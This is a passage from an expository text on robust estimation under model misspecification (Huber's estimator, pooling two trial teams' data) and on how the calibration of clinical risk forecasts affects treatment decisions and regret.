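where Φ is the normal distribution with the mean of interest as its centre, ε is a known fraction and H is any distribution symmetric around the same centre. As in Wald's game, Nature picks H, and the statistician's loss is the estimator's variance in large samples, multiplied by the number of measurements.

His solution is a compromise between the mean and the median. Instead of squared or absolute distances to the measurements, Huber's estimator minimises the sum of ρ(distance), where

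ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| < k, and k|t| − k²/2 otherwise.

A measurement within k of the estimate influences it in proportion to its distance, as with the mean. Beyond k, the influence stays constant. The minimax value of k for ε = 0.1 is 1.14 standard deviations. The table gives the scaled variances in units of the variance of an uncontaminated measurement.

| Estimator | No contamination | 10% with three times the standard deviation | Worst symmetric 10% |
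|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.80 | Infinite |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 1.49 |

The middle column is an example John Tukey used in 1960. Frank Hampel's 1973 survey, *Robust Estimation*, calls the amount of contamination realistic but its spread too mild, and puts the mean's efficiency at about 70% of the best attainable. Huber's estimator has 8% higher variance than the mean when the data contain no errors, but does much better than the mean when they do. Lecture slides from UBC (2015) describe a related problem from Hampel's 1967 dissertation. He set a limit on how far a small amount of bad data could move the estimate, then looked for the estimator within that limit that had the lowest variance under the normal model.

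This result differs from the previous one, which found maximum likelihood optimal, because the two penalize departures from the model differently. Here the mean, which is the maximum likelihood estimate under a normal model, can do infinitely badly, because Huber allows any 10% contamination without penalty, however large the sample. The previous result penalizes departures by their Kullback-Leibler divergence. Even Tukey's mild contamination has a divergence from the normal model of about 0.19 per measurement, or 77 for 400 measurements, compared with 2.0 for the 55% coin. This penalty makes outliers so implausible that they hardly affect the choice of estimator. The optimality of maximum likelihood under it should therefore not reassure a researcher who expects a few mistyped blood pressures in every hundred.

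Huber's numbers also rely on symmetry. If all the bad measurements lie far out on one side, 10% contamination can shift the median by up to 0.14 standard deviations, Huber's estimator by up to about 0.17, and the mean by any amount, however large the sample.

### When part of the model deserves more trust

With two teams, the researcher has a reason to use an estimator other than maximum likelihood. Andrews and colleagues represent trust in team 1 with moment constraints, which require certain averages to behave as the model predicts. The average outcomes of team 1's treated and untreated patients must match μ₁ and μ₀, and half of its patients must get the treatment. The researcher also chooses M, the number of moments of these averages that the failure does not change. The averages are correct in expectation if M = 1, and their variances and covariances are also correct if M = 2.

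If M = 1, maximum likelihood stays optimal, and the researcher should pool both teams' data as if nothing were wrong. The constraint makes no difference because the worst case exaggerates errors equally in both directions, which leaves the expectations unchanged. For example, a failure that inflated team 1's estimate in half of all trials and deflated it in the other half would satisfy the constraint but raise the squared error. Setting M = 2 rules out such a failure by limiting how strongly different patients' outcomes can depend on each other. Team 1's estimate then has the mean squared error that the model predicts, so the researcher can rely on it.

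When M is at least 2, the best rule under squared error takes the maximum likelihood estimate and adds a multiple of the amount by which team 1's averages miss their predicted values. The multiple is the same for all such M because the worst case for such a rule is a normal distribution, whose mean and variance determine all its other moments.

If the constraint applies only to team 1's estimate of the effect, the rule is a weighted average of the two teams' estimates. The table gives λ and the penalised losses in multiples of 0.00225, the pooled estimate's mean squared error under the model.

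| λ | Best weight on team 2 | Best rule | Pooled estimate | Team 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.20 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 32% | 1.39 | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.61 | Infinite | 2.00 |

Once λ falls to 1, distorting team 2's results raises the pooled estimate's squared error at least as fast as it raises the penalty, so the worst case has no limit. Even then, the best rule gives team 2 a fifth of the weight.

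Economists often write down a complete model but, because they don't trust it, estimate its parameters from only a few chosen averages that the model should reproduce. In the trial, that amounts to discarding team 2. Andrews and colleagues conclude that this practice is best only for someone with an extreme fear of misspecification, when λ is close to zero.

Adusumilli goes further, arguing that a fear of misspecification alone never justifies it. He recommends maximum likelihood over the simulated method of moments, which matches chosen averages in simulated data to those in the real data. When researchers match more averages than they have parameters, he also recommends weighting the averages by how precisely the data determine them. But he assumes that no part of the model is more doubtful than any other. He accepts that someone who thinks some failures are more likely than others might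 choose a different estimator, but asks them to say which failures and why. In the example of the two teams, the researcher could easily do so.

### Doing without a value for λ

Nobody has a natural sense of what λ should be, so Andrews and colleagues, following earlier work by Armstrong, Kline and Sun, look for rules that do tolerably well for all values of it. For each λ, they divide a rule's penalised loss by the lowest attainable loss, and then take the largest of these ratios. In the trial, the largest ratio is infinite for the pooled estimate and 2 for always using team 1 alone, which doubles the error if team 2 did nothing wrong.

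One simple rule is soft thresholding. If the pooled estimate is within a distance τ of team 1's own estimate, the researcher reports the pooled estimate. Otherwise, the researcher reports the value between the two that is τ away from team 1's estimate. With 200 patients per team, the best τ is about 0.018, so if the pooled estimate is 0.10 and team 1's is 0.15, the researcher reports 0.132. Whatever team 2 did, the reported value is never more than 0.018 from team 1's estimate.

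| Estimate | Both teams followed the protocol | Team 2's data could be anything |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.0023 | About 0.30 in the example above |
| Team 1 alone | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| Soft thresholding | 0.0034 | At most 0.0068 |

Its largest ratio is about 1.5. A smoother rule, which gives team 1 more weight as the two estimates move apart, has nearly the same ratio, and so does a far more flexible rule that Andrews and colleagues fitted numerically. There is therefore little to gain from a more complicated formula. Andrews and colleagues leave open whether a loss up to 50% higher is acceptable in return for not having to choose λ, and the researcher must still decide which team to trust. With these two teams, a ratio of 1.5 is a modest improvement on the ratio of 2 from ignoring team 2, but if team 1 had only a sixth of the patients, ignoring team 2 would have a ratio of 6.

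### Uncertainty about the effect and doubt about the model

The criteria above take the worst case over every pair of success rates, including pairs that the data make very improbable. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, October 2026) gives a less extreme approach, though its model is for evaluating uncertain losses, not for choosing estimators. The model has a posterior distribution for the decision-maker's uncertainty about θ, a separate setting for how averse they are to that uncertainty, and a limit ε on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one.

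Suppose 140 of 200 treated patients recover, and a doctor wants a cautious figure for the next patient's chance of recovery. One version of the method averages the lowest 40% of the posterior, which gives 0.67. Also allowing for a model error as large as the difference between success rates of 70% and 64% lowers the figure to 0.61. If 14,000 of 20,000 patients had recovered, the two figures would be 0.70 and 0.64. The larger trial nearly removes the allowance for uncertainty about θ but doesn't change the allowance for a wrong model, because ε applies to the next patient's outcome and not to the whole data set. Keeping the allowance for a wrong model seems right for the Pennsylvania trial.

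Van Oosten and Wang also warn against averaging risk measures over the posterior. For example, a bank might have to report the average of its worst 5% of losses on a loan that costs it 1 if the loan fails. If the bank is sure that the chance of failure is 5%, it reports 1. If it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0 or 10%, the reports for those two cases are 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, so being uncertain about the chance of failure makes the bank appear safer. Their method avoids this by taking the worst case over a range of averaged models. A similar problem affects an earlier proposal to average worst-case expected losses over the posterior.

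### What the effect means when the model is wrong

All of these comparisons measure an estimate's distance from a true value, so the true value has to exist even if the model is false. Andrews and colleagues state this as an assumption. The effect of a drug in the national population meets it, because the success rates there do not depend on how the trial went. A parameter that describes a consumer's tastes within a particular formula may have no true value if people do not choose by that formula.

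Even a treatment effect can be ambiguous if patients affect each other. Suppose that 60% of people avoid an infection if nobody has the vaccine and 85% do if everybody has it. In a trial that vaccinates half of a town, 80% of vaccinated people stay healthy, and so do 70% of the others, who meet fewer infected neighbours than they would if nobody were vaccinated. The difference in means is 0.10 on average. This is an unbiased estimate of the benefit to one person of being vaccinated when half the town is, but it is 0.15 too low as an estimate of the benefit of vaccinating everybody rather than nobody.

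Huber faced the same difficulty with asymmetric contamination, where the centre of the normal part, the mean of the whole mixture and the median of the mixture are three different numbers. He assumed symmetry, which makes them equal whenever the mean exists. A vaccine researcher cannot rely on such an assumption, and must choose which effect to estimate, 0.10 or 0.25, before the squared error of any estimate is defined.

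## Treating patients by predicted risk: when predicted loss matches actual loss

A trial estimates the average effect of a treatment, but some patients need the treatment more than others. Doctors therefore often use a risk model, a formula that estimates the probability of an event such as a heart attack from a patient's age, test results and other features. They treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, which depends on the losses from treating and from not treating. If the predictions are wrong, doctors may treat the wrong patients, and the actual losses may differ from those they expected.

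Suppose that treatment always prevents the event. An untreated event has a loss of 9, and treating someone who would have stayed well has a loss of 1. The other two combinations have no loss. For a patient with risk p, the expected loss is 1 − p with treatment and 9p without it, so the doctor should treat if

1 − p < 9p, or p > 0.10.

With a loss of A for an unneeded treatment and B for an untreated event, the threshold is

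t = A/(A + B).

One can also work out the ratio of losses from the threshold, because A/B = t/(1 − t). A doctor who treats at risks above 20% must think an untreated event is four times as bad as an unneeded treatment.

Now suppose that a model predicts a risk of 0.12 for a group of patients, but only 6% of them would have the event. The doctor treats them and expects a loss of 0.88 per patient. The actual loss is 0.94, whereas the loss without treatment would have been 0.06 × 9 = 0.54. The doctor's estimate of the loss is off by 0.06, and the regret is 0.40. An error in the forecast need not cause regret. If the model predicts 0.30 where the true rate is 0.15, the loss is 0.85 instead of the expected 0.70, but treating is still right, because the loss without treatment would be 1.35. In general, the regret is (A + B)|t − q| if the forecast and the true rate q lie on opposite sides of the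 threshold t, and zero otherwise.

### How errors in predicted risk change net benefit

Medical researchers often score risk models by their net benefit. If a doctor using the model treats TP patients who would have had the event and FP patients who would not, out of N patients in all, the net benefit is

TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

The average loss per patient is B times the difference between the event rate and the net benefit, so the model with the highest net benefit has the lowest expected loss. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. A model is harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of treating no one or of treating everyone, because the doctor would do better to ignore it.

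Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated models that predicted the wrong risks to find out when this happens. Each simulation predicted the event from a single measurement, which had a standard normal distribution among patients without the event and a higher mean among those with it. They used six values for that mean and event rates of 1%, 20% and 70%, with 500,000 simulated patients for each combination. They calculated the correct risks, then either multiplied every patient's odds by the same factor or made the risks too extreme or too similar.

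The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients for one of their settings, calculated directly from the normal distributions. The event rate is 20%, and the measurement has a mean of 1 among patients with the event. The overestimating model multiplies everyone's odds by 2.7, raising a 20% risk to 40%. The underestimating model divides the odds by 2.7, lowering a 20% risk to 8%.

| Rule | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.40 |
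|---|---|---|
| Correct risks | 126 | 26 |
| Overestimated risks | 117 | −29 |
| Underestimated risks | 103 | 10 |
| Treat everyone | 111 | −333 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

Both errors always reduce net benefit, but each is harmful at only one of these thresholds. Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern throughout, with harm only when a model underestimated risk at a threshold below the event rate or overestimated it at a threshold above. Models whose risks were too extreme could be harmful on both sides of the event rate, while those whose risks were too close to the average lost net benefit but were never harmful. The damage was smaller when the measurement separated the two kinds of patient well.

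Hoessly (2026) explains in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that using a model is better than treating no one exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects for treatment exceeds the threshold. It is better than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the other patients is below the threshold. In the table, 36% of the patients the overestimating model selects at the 0.40 threshold would have the event, so using that model is worse than treating no one. At the 0.10 threshold, 11% of the patients the underestimating model does not select have the event, so using it is worse than treating everyone.

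Miscalibration can also make a model that uses more information look or be worse than a simpler one. Van Calster and Vickers added a second useful measurement to a calibrated model. When the extended model was miscalibrated, it had a lower net benefit than the simpler model at some thresholds.

Their real example concerns men who have had chemotherapy for testicular cancer that had spread. Surgeons often remove the remaining lymph nodes, but the operation has no benefit if the nodes contain only benign tissue. Van Calster and Vickers built a model to predict benign tissue from 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had it, and tested the model on 315 patients in Indiana, 27% of whom had it. The predictions for Indiana were too extreme. If surgeons had skipped the operation whenever the predicted probability of benign tissue exceeded a threshold between 0.65 and 0.90, using the model would have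 been worse than operating on everyone. These are the relevant thresholds if leaving a tumour behind is much worse than an unneeded operation. The harm disappeared after Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated the model, but they fitted the correction to the same 315 patients, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new patients.

A doctor who uses a single treatment threshold does not need every predicted risk to be accurate. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* considers models that rank patients correctly, so that a higher predicted risk means a higher event rate. Among the recalibrated versions of such a model, the ones with the highest net benefit are exactly those calibrated at the treatment threshold. Errors far from the threshold then don't affect who gets treated, but they can matter to doctors and patients with other thresholds.

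### Two guarantees of calibrated forecasts

If the forecasts are calibrated, the event happens to a share v of the patients with a forecast of v. Let L(a, y) be the loss of action a, where y is 1 if the event would happen without treatment and 0 otherwise. Suppose a doctor follows any rule that chooses a from the forecast alone. All patients with the forecast v then get the same action, and their average loss is

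v L(a, 1) + (1 − v) L(a, 0).

The doctor would calculate the same expected loss from the forecast, so the predicted loss equals the actual expected loss for each forecast, and therefore on average. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call this guarantee "no surprises".

The other guarantee, "no regrets", is that no rule based on the forecast alone has a lower expected loss than acting as if the forecast were correct. A doctor who trusts the forecast picks the action that minimises the expression above. That expression is the actual average loss for patients with that forecast, so no other action has a lower average loss for them. Choosing this way for every v minimises the average loss over all patients, just as minimising posterior expected loss for each observation minimises Bayes risk.

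Both proofs work for any loss function, so doctors with different thresholds can all rely on the same forecasts. The no-regrets guarantee also implies that a calibrated model is never harmful, because "treat everyone" and "treat no one" are among the rules based on the forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove the converse, that if trusting the forecasts is the best rule for every loss function, the forecasts must be calibrated. Squared error, where the action is a number to report, is enough to prove this. The regret from reporting v when the true rate is q is (v − q)², which is zero only if v = q.

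These ideas come from research on weather forecasting and Bayesian statistics. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that Bayesians must expect their own forecasts to be calibrated in the long run. But the forecasts may be miscalibrated if the model is wrong, just as the neutrino team's simulated intervals may then have the wrong coverage. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can make calibrated forecasts without a model. Their method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, with some randomisation, and its calibration error tends to zero even if an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts picks each outcome. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that such forecasts also become calibrated by the standard of every bounded loss function, so anyone who trusts them has almost no regret in the long run.

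### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster who always states the overall event rate is calibrated but uninformative, as Simeone points out in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). The same is true of the manufacturer who states 10% for every batch.

Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a 2% risk and the other half have a 20% risk. The losses are 9 and 1, and the threshold is 0.10. The table compares three forecasters. Anna gives everyone the average risk, Ben gives the correct risks, and Carla can tell the two groups apart but exaggerates the difference in risk.

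| Forecaster | Forecasts for the two groups | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 11% and 11% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.098 |
| Ben | 2% and 20% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.090 |
| Carla | 1% and 40% | 0.345 | 0.49 | 0.110 |

Anna and Ben are both calibrated, so the doctor's actual loss matches the predicted loss with either of them. But Anna's forecasts lead the doctor to treat everyone, which results in almost twice the loss of treating only the high-risk group. Carla is the only miscalibrated forecaster and has the largest squared error, yet her forecasts lead to the same decisions as Ben's. With her forecasts, the doctor's losses would be higher than predicted, but the doctor would have no regret at this threshold. A doctor with a threshold of 0.30 would have some regret, because Carla's forecasts would lead to treating the patients with a 20% risk.

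Foster and Hart describe a standard way to split the mean squared error into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the event rates, and the refinement part is the error that would remain after correcting the forecasts. Ben and Carla have the same refinement part, 0.090, because they sort the patients into the same groups. Carla's calibration part is 0.020. Someone who noticed her mistake could correct it with a table of past results, but no such correction would make Anna's forecasts informative.

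### The worst loss from trusting a forecast

Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much harm the errors can do. The most common measure of these errors is the average calibration error E, the average absolute gap between a forecast and the event rate among the cases that receive it. A gap of 0.05 counts the same in E wherever it occurs, although the doctor has regret only if the treatment threshold lies between the forecast and the event rate.

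In 2024 Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu proposed the calibration decision loss D, a measure based on regret. For a given decision problem, the regret is the expected loss of trusting the forecast minus the expected loss of the best rule based on the forecast. D is the largest regret over all decision problems with any number of actions and losses between 0 and 1. If D is small, trusting the forecasts leads to little regret in any of these problems.

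Gopalan and Hu show that

E² ≤ D ≤ 2E.

If a forecast is wrong by g, the user misjudges the expected loss of any action by at most g, since losses differ by at most 1. The user may overrate the chosen action by g and underrate the best action by g, so the chosen action's expected loss exceeds the best action's by at most 2g. Averaging over the forecasts gives the upper bound of 2E. The lower bound comes from squared error, for which the regret is the average squared gap and therefore at least E².

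Two examples show that D can be near either bound. Suppose a forecaster always says 50% but the event happens 55% of the time, so E is 0.05. A user has to guess whether the event will happen, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. The forecast gives no reason to prefer either guess, so a user who trusts it may always guess that the event will not happen and be wrong 55% of the time. Always guessing that it will happen would be wrong 45% of the time, so the regret is 0.10, or 2E.

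Now suppose the forecasts are spread evenly between 5% and 100% and each is 5 points too high, so E is again 0.05. In the guessing problem, the user errs only on forecasts between 50% and 55%, about one in 19, and loses 0.05 on average in those cases, so the regret is about 0.0026. Gopalan and Hu prove that no other bounded problem has a higher regret with these forecasts. Forecasters with the same average calibration error can therefore differ by a factor of almost 40 in their maximum regret.

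The limit on regret is D times the largest possible loss, so it is 9D when that loss is 9. If an untreated event were 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded treatment, a D of 0.0026 would allow a regret of up to 2.6 unneeded treatments per patient. That limit would be no use to a doctor, who could treat everyone and lose at most one unneeded treatment per patient.

### Estimating the worst loss from a sample

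Calculating D requires the true event rate for each forecast, but a model that uses continuous measurements may never give the same risk twice. Tiny differences between forecasts can then have a large effect. Gopalan and Hu consider two cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A forecaster who says 50% for both is perfectly calibrated, but one who says 49.9% for the first and 50.1% for the second has an average calibration error of 0.499, because each forecast is now given for only one case and the two should have been 0% and 100%.

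Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show why a larger sample does not help. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and are perfectly calibrated. In any sample, each forecast appears only once, so some rule maps every forecast to the outcome that followed it. Under squared error, trusting the forecasts then has an apparent regret of at least 1/9, and about 0.24 on average, however large the sample, even though the true regret is zero. They conclude that no measure can both limit the regret of everyone who trusts the exact forecasts and reliably approach zero on samples from calibrated forecasters.

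Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to compare the trusting user only with users who correct the forecasts in some simple way. Gopalan and colleagues work out which sets of corrections make the regret possible to estimate. It can be estimated when the corrections must preserve the order of the forecasts, such as by lowering all the high ones, but not when they only have to be smooth, meaning that they change slowly as the forecast changes. A smooth correction can still wiggle very slightly above and below a threshold, and so assign each patient in the sample to treatment or no treatment separately. However, order-preserving corrections can't fix a model that gives some high-risk patients lower forecasts than low-risk ones.

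The other way is to change how the user acts. Bairaktari and colleagues have the user round each forecast before trusting it, so that many patients share a rounded forecast and the sample contains evidence about their event rate. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, sets how coarse the rounding is to balance the error from rounding against the remaining calibration error. The table shows how fast each measure's estimation error shrinks as the number of forecasts, T, grows when the forecaster is calibrated.

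| Measure | Whose regret it limits | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Anyone who trusts the exact forecast | Does not shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | The same, but only against order-preserving corrections | 1/√T |
| Average calibration error after rounding | Anyone who rounds first | 1/T^(1/3) |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | Anyone who rounds first | At most (log T)/√T |

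No measure that limits everyone's regret can have an error that shrinks faster than 1/√T, so the new measure is nearly optimal for large samples. These rates leave out constants. If those constants were all 1, an error of 0.01 would require a million forecasts for the third measure and about two million for the fourth, whose rate includes a logarithm. Theory alone therefore does not show that the new measure is better at ordinary sample sizes. In experiments, though, it varied less between samples than the others in most settings.

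The guarantee is also fairly loose. If the measure equals α, the regret of a user who rounds is at most 4α on the scale from 0 to 1. For a doctor whose largest loss is 9, an α of 0.05 allows a regret of up to 1.8, which is worse than treating everyone. The rounding is also random. At this α, the doctor would round to a multiple of 1/32, so a forecast of 12% would become 12.5% with probability 0.84 and 9.4% otherwise, and 16% of such patients would go untreated by chance. Bairaktari and colleagues note that always rounding down gives similar guarantees, but small changes in the forecasts can then change the measure abruptly.

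### When trusting a partly calibrated forecast is the minimax choice

A particular user may not need forecasts that are calibrated for every decision. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who knows only that the forecasts satisfy certain conditions. The user wants the rule with the lowest worst-case expected loss over all processes consistent with those conditions.

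The most important condition is decision calibration. For each action, the average forecast must equal the event rate among the cases in which a user who trusts the forecasts would take that action. For the doctor, the two must match among patients with forecasts above 0.10 and also among the rest. Full calibration requires the event rate to match the forecast at every forecast value.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that under decision calibration, trusting the forecast is the minimax choice. As in the proof for the Hodges-Lehmann estimator, it is enough to show that the rule has constant expected loss and is the best rule in one of the permitted cases. The loss is constant because it depends only on the event rate among the patients who receive each action, which decision calibration fixes. Trusting the forecast is the best rule when every forecast is exactly right, which is one of the permitted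 cases. Further calibration conditions rule out some cases but never this one, so the conclusion still holds.

Decision calibration gives the doctor the no-surprises guarantee, but only a weaker form of no regrets. Suppose that half of the treated patients have a forecast of 0.12 and half 0.40, while the true rates are 0.06 and 0.46. Both pairs average 0.26, so the condition holds, and the average loss is 0.74, as predicted. A doctor who knew the true rates would leave the first half untreated and lower the loss by 0.40 for each of them. But the condition would also hold if the true rates were 0.18 and 0.34, and then leaving the first half untreated would raise the loss by 0.80 for each of them. Someone who knows only that the forecasts are decision calibrated cannot tell which case holds.

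Under weaker conditions, the minimax rule may ignore the forecasts. If the user knows only that the average forecast equals the overall event rate, the worst case is that every patient has the same risk, and the best response is to treat everyone or no one. If the condition holds within each of several forecast ranges, the best response is to act on the average forecast for the patient's range. These rules are as cautious as the midpoint predictor for missing survey answers, and a doctor with any reason to think the model can rank patients would want to use that information.

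Kiyani and colleagues tested an intermediate condition, which requires the product of the forecast and its error to average zero. Training a neural network to minimise squared error approximately produces this condition if the network's last layer is linear. They trained networks on two data sets, daily bicycle rentals and California house prices. The user chooses one of three levels of capacity or investment, and the payoff rises with the number of riders or the price. The outcomes and forecasts lie between 0 and 1. The table gives average payoffs on test data, so higher is better.

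| Test | Bicycles, trusting | Bicycles, minimax | Houses, trusting | Houses, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the minimax rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The minimax rule gives up 2% to 4% of the payoff on ordinary data and gains 5% to 7% in the worst case for trusting the predictions. Someone who averages over the two situations should use it for the bicycles only if the worst case has a probability above about 37%, and for the houses only above about 45%. Those are high probabilities for outcomes that Kiyani and colleagues constructed to be as harmful as the condition allows. In the housing problem, the highest investment is never the best choice, because moving up to it from the middle one adds at most 0.135 to the return and 0.15 to the cost.

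### Subgroups, extra information and new populations

Both guarantees concern averages over all patients with the same forecast. A forecast of 12% can be calibrated even if the risk is 6% for the women who receive it and 18% for an equal number of men. The doctor should then treat only the men, but will treat the women too if the forecast is the only information available. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish this ordinary, "moderate" calibration from "strong" calibration, which requires the right event rate for every combination of the model's inputs. They consider strong calibration unrealistic. Four inputs with three levels each already produce 81 combinations, so a sample of 100 patients averages barely more than one patient per combination. Gopalan and Hu describe a compromise, multicalibration, which requires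 calibration within each of a chosen set of subgroups. The data limit how many subgroups the forecaster can check.

Doctors may also have information that the model does not use. Suppose that half of the patients with a calibrated forecast of 12% smoke, that the model does not include smoking, and that the risks are 20% for smokers and 4% for the others. Treating everyone gives an expected loss of 0.88 per patient. Treating only the smokers gives 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.04 × 9 = 0.58. The no-regrets guarantee still holds, because it covers only rules based on the forecast alone. Jessica Hullman (2024), writing on a statistics blog, objects that people often cite the guarantee without this restriction. Hospitals keep doctors involved partly because they expect doctors to notice what a model misses, and if doctors had no extra information, the hospital could automate the decision. She adds that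 doctors must answer for individual decisions, and a guarantee about averages does not show that a particular patient received the right treatment.

Finally, a model that is calibrated for one population may be miscalibrated for another. Suppose a hospital with an event rate of 20% develops a calibrated model, and a second hospital with an event rate of 10% adopts it. Suppose also that patients with the event have the same distribution of test results at both hospitals, and so do patients without it. By Bayes' theorem, the true odds for every patient at the second hospital are 4/9 of the odds the model predicts. A forecast of 12% then corresponds to a true risk of about 6%, the error in the example at the start of this section. The heart disease model that British guidelines once recommended had a similar fault. Van Calster and Vickers cite a test on a large group of British patients in which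 it overestimated risk and was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and higher.

The second hospital can correct the forecasts if it has enough of its own data. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it to estimate how the event rate varies with the forecast. At an event rate of 10%, that takes about 2,000 patients. With fewer, the hospital can estimate a single correction to everyone's odds. This is enough here because the odds are wrong by the same factor for every patient. If the distribution of test results among patients with the event also differs between the two hospitals, a single correction may leave some forecasts on the wrong side of the threshold.
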